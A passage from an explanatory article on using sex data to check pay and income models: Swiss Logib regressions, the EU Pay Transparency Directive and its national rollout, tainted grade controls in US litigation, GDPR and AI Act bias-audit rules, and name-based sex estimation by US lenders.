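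The best argument for accuracy as a defence is that a lender or employer didn't create the differences it measures. If fewer women than men earn $15.50 an hour, a lender that approves fewer women is responding to a fact about repayment. A law that made the lender ignore that fact would shift the cost of other people's discrimination onto the lender and its customers. President Trump made a version of this argument against Colorado's original law in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, warning that the law might force models to produce false results.

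The running example shows why accuracy can't be the only test. The occupation-only model is slightly more accurate than the sex-averaged one, but only because it deducts extra from care workers, most of whom are women. If a gain in accuracy were always a sufficient justification, the law would forbid developers to use sex but let them recover it through another column.

What the model predicts also matters. In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), an employer defended its hiring tests by showing that supervisors ranked high scorers better. The Supreme Court rejected the evidence, partly because nobody knew what standards the supervisors had applied. A model trained to predict past salaries has the same weakness if it is used to set new ones. A lender is in a stronger position because it needs to know what an applicant actually earns. Under European law, however, it would still have to justify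 inferring the applicant's wage from her occupation when it could have asked for a payslip.

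## Laws that allow or require sex data for checking pay and models

Employers can't set pay using a regression with sex as an input, but they can use one to check for pay gaps, because equal pay law restricts how employers treat people and measuring a gap doesn't change anyone's pay. For the employer in the running example, running the regression on last year's payroll is the simplest way to find out that the women in each job earn 9.5% less than the men. Massachusetts encourages such checks by giving employers a defence against pay claims if they have reviewed their pay in good faith within the last three years and made progress on any gaps. Switzerland requires larger employers to check.

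### The Swiss pay regression

Since 2020, Swiss employers with 100 or more staff have had to analyse pay by sex, have an independent body review the analysis, and tell their staff the result. They must repeat the analysis every four years unless it shows that they comply with equal-pay law. The law sets no fines, and a government review in 2025 found that more than half of these employers had not met all their duties.

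Employers may choose their own method if it is scientifically sound, but the government offers a free tool called Logib. Its standard version fits the regression

log(pay) = a + b₁ × education + b₂ × experience + b₃ × experience² + b₄ × years of service + skill level + position + δ × woman.

Pay is monthly and converted to full-time hours. Skill level describes how demanding the work is, and position is the person's rank in the hierarchy. Experience is potential experience rather than actual years worked. The coefficient δ is the adjusted pay gap in log points, and 100 × (e^δ − 1) converts it to a percentage.

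When federal authorities use Logib to check companies that bid for public contracts, they allow a tolerance of 5%, or 0.051 in log pay. A company fails only if its gap exceeds the tolerance by more than chance would explain, which in the usual one-sided test means by at least 1.645 standard errors. For example, a large company with a coefficient of −0.06 (a gap of 5.8%) and a standard error of 0.004 would exceed the tolerance by 2.2 standard errors and fail. A small company with a coefficient of −0.10 (9.5%) and a standard error of 0.035 would exceed it by only 1.4 standard errors and pass. The test therefore reduces the risk that small employers fail by chance, but some of them can pass with larger gaps than a large company could.

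The main argument for the tolerance is that the regression leaves out legitimate reasons for pay differences, such as performance. But missing variables can also hide discrimination, so a gap of 4% doesn't prove that an employer pays fairly.

Logib has no column for occupation. If care work and other work in the running example require the same skill level and rank, the coefficient on sex is −0.18, a gap of 16.5%. If the employer codes care work as less demanding, the coefficient is −0.10. The employer does the coding, and the independent review mainly checks that the employer followed the procedure, a much weaker test than evaluating the jobs again.

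### The EU Pay Transparency Directive

The EU's 2023 directive uses simple averages instead of a regression. Employers with at least 100 workers must report seven measures, including the average and median pay gaps and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. Employers with 250 or more workers must report every year, and smaller ones every three years. The first reports are due on 7 June 2027, or on 7 June 2031 for employers with 100 to 149 workers.

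In the running example, the average gap is 16% but the median gap is 26%, because the median woman does care work and the median man doesn't. The employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if the gap reaches 5% within any category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value, and the employer neither justifies it on objective, gender-neutral grounds nor corrects it within six months. The overall average and median gaps don't oblige the employer to act.

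The employer in the example would have a gap of 9.5% in each job if it treated them as separate categories, and 16% if it combined them. The directive limits this choice by requiring employers to compare jobs by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, so a different job title isn't enough to separate them. Unlike the Swiss test, the 5% trigger makes no allowance for chance. In a category of four women and five men, one highly paid specialist could set it off, although the employer could then explain the difference.

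Only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta put the directive into national law by the deadline of 7 June 2026, according to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a monitor run by a pay-equity software company. Greece followed in July. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker*, updated on 20 November, adds Spain, which acted by decree-law.

| State | Duties began | First reports from employers with 150 or more workers |
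|---|---|---|
| Malta | 5 June 2026 | 7 June 2027 |
| Slovakia | 7 June 2026 | 7 June 2027 |
| Italy | 7 June 2026 | 7 June 2027 |
| Lithuania | 7 June 2026, in part | 1 March 2028 |
| Greece | 1 November 2026 | 7 June 2027 |
| Spain | 19 November 2026 | Before 8 June 2027 |

In Lithuania, employers will send monthly pay records for each employee to the social insurance authority, which will calculate pay gaps itself. Spain extends reporting to employers with 50 workers. Italy sets no fine for neglecting the transparency duties themselves, but an employer that neglects them may have to prove in court that it didn't discriminate.

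Finland's parliament passed its laws on 11 November, but the president has not yet ratified them. Germany has published no bill. Sweden has a complete draft, but its government doesn't intend to introduce it because it wants the EU to renegotiate the directive. An Estonian minister has said the country would rather pay a fine than burden businesses. The European Commission restated in July that it would enforce the directive (Davies, *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*, 2026), but it had opened no formal proceedings by 18 September (Euractiv, *Règles de transparence salariale*, 2026).

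### Grades that may result from discrimination

Swiss and EU checks on pay depend on how employers classify jobs. In American pay litigation, job grade is the usual example of a "tainted" control, meaning one that the employer's discrimination may have shaped. Suppose the employer in the running example creates a junior and a senior grade in each job, pays juniors 0.10 less, and makes nearly all the women junior and nearly all the men senior. A regression that controls for grade would then show no pay gap between women and men, although the women earn almost as little as before.

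Leaving grade out can be just as misleading. If senior staff really do harder work and the employer promotes fairly, a regression without grade makes legitimate pay differences look like discrimination. An analyst can test whether bias has affected grades by checking whether women have lower grades than men who had the same qualifications when hired. This test requires good hiring records and can't detect bias in how the employer judged those qualifications.

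American courts mostly decide from the evidence in each case whether a pay regression should control for job grade. In Bazemore v. Friday (1986), a case about race and pay, the Supreme Court held that a regression doesn't have to include every measurable factor. Omitting a variable normally makes a regression less convincing but still admissible. Claimants can therefore offer one that omits grade, though they may still lose if they can't show that discrimination affected grades. Women on the faculty of the State University of New York at New Paltz left academic rank out of their regression because the university decided who got promoted. In Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz (1989), an appeals court accepted rank as a control and ruled against them because they hadn't proved discrimination in promotion.

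Employers also take a legal risk when they adjust pay based on a regression that omits relevant factors. Virginia Commonwealth University raised women's pay after a study found an unexplained gap, but the study had no measure of performance. Male professors sued, and in 1996 an appeals court sent the case to trial because performance might have explained the gap. Measuring the gap was lawful, but raising pay for one sex was a pay decision, so the university had to be able to show that the gap was real.

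European law lets claimants challenge how their jobs are graded. In Britain, an employer can normally defeat an equal-value claim with a job evaluation that rated the claimant's job lower, but the tribunal can disregard the evaluation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that it discriminates by sex. The EU directive requires employers to use gender-neutral criteria and not to undervalue soft skills, which matter a lot in care work. Italy's version weakens this protection somewhat. According to Deloitte, it presumes that the job levels in national collective agreements comply, so a woman who thinks her agreement undervalues care work has to overcome that presumption.

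### Sex under European data protection law

Employers usually know their workers' sex, but lenders and software developers may need to collect it before they can check a model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. Sex isn't a special category, so a company needs only one of the ordinary legal bases to process it. An employer that must report pay gaps can rely on that legal obligation. A lender that audits its income model would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against those of its customers.

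The company must still have a good reason to collect the data. In January 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled against the French railway's practice of making customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The railway didn't need the title to provide the journey, and it could have used a neutral greeting. Measuring a gap between women and men is a better reason, because an accurate measurement requires data on sex.

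Sex can become sensitive data when combined with other columns. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data get the stricter protection given to special categories if someone can infer a special category from them. A file that records a man's sex and his spouse's reveals something about his sexual orientation. Developers who use household data like the American census files would therefore be safer removing the spouse's sex before an audit in Europe.

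### The AI Act's exception for finding bias

An audit by ethnicity needs one of the GDPR's stricter exceptions, and the EU's AI Act provides one. The original Act limited this exception to companies that develop AI systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. All of these companies and users may process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, among other harms.

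Under Article 4a, a company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. The company must restrict access, use safeguards such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed the data. It may not give other parties access to the data, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

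The developer of an income model can compare women with men without Article 4a, but needs it or another exception to compare women of different ethnic groups. The word "correct" also suggests that the developer may use ethnicity in training to average out its effect, as in sex-averaged predictions. However, the conditions make repeated checks difficult. A lender that retrains its model every year may have to collect ethnicity again each time, and the ban on access by other parties appears to make it hard to hire an outside auditor. Such limits exist because a file listing people's ethnicity can do serious harm if someone leaks or misuses it. The EU's data protection bodies argued in January 2026 for keeping the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps it.

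Article 4a allows bias checks, and Article 10 requires them for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these systems include tools for recruiting and managing workers and for credit scoring, so they probably also include income models used in such decisions. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it to score individuals, and employers must tell workers before using one on them.

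These duties were to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. Ceccon and colleagues complained in 2025 that the law left the method for detecting bias completely undefined. The Act also doesn't specify whether to use demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration, so two providers could test the same income model, reach opposite conclusions about its fairness, and both believe they had complied.

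### How American lenders estimate sex

Regulation B bars American lenders from using sex in credit decisions and generally bars them from asking applicants about it. But lenders must ask about sex when someone applies for a mortgage on their main home, so that regulators can monitor the results. They may also ask as part of a self-test, a study that checks their own compliance. Another exception covers some small-business loans, but in May 2026 the CFPB narrowed it by excluding agricultural loans, merchant cash advances and very small transactions.

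A credit card issuer therefore usually has no record of sex for an ordinary audit, so it estimates sex from first names, using Social Security Administration birth records that count the girls and boys given each name. This works well for most common American names but poorly for names that both sexes use or that rarely appear in the records. In 2018 Lucía Santamaría and Helena Mihaljević tested five name-based services on about 7,000 names from several countries. The services got wrong or couldn't classify between about 8% and 22% of the names, and Asian names were particularly difficult.

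Random mistakes make a gap look smaller. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and the guess is wrong for a share e of each, then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

The lender that approved 80% of men and 40% of women would measure approval rates of 78% and 42% if 5% of its guesses about sex were wrong. It could divide the measured gap of 36 points by 0.9 to recover the true gap of 40 points. This correction fails if the mistakes are related to income. If a service can't classify many immigrants' names and the lender drops those people, the audit describes only the remaining applicants.

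Guessing sex from the income model's own features is much worse than guessing it from first names, which the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender treats every care worker as a woman and everyone else as a man, then audits the occupation-only model. It would measure a gap of 0.242 in predicted log pay, although the true gap between women and men is 0.097. The guess exaggerates the gap because it is based on occupation, which also determines the predictions.

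Race is harder to estimate than sex. Lenders usually estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm working for a lenders' trade association, found in 2014 that this method identified only 24% of Black mortgage borrowers when classifying someone as Black required an estimated probability of at least 80%.

Letting card issuers ask about sex would make audits more accurate, and mortgage lenders already collect it. The objection is that staff who can see an applicant's sex may use it, though an issuer could keep the answers in a separate file that only auditors can open. Removing the effects test from Regulation B has also weakened the federal incentive for card issuers to run these audits. Card issuers in states with their own disparate-impact rules still have good reason to run the audits, and for now they have to infer sex from first names.
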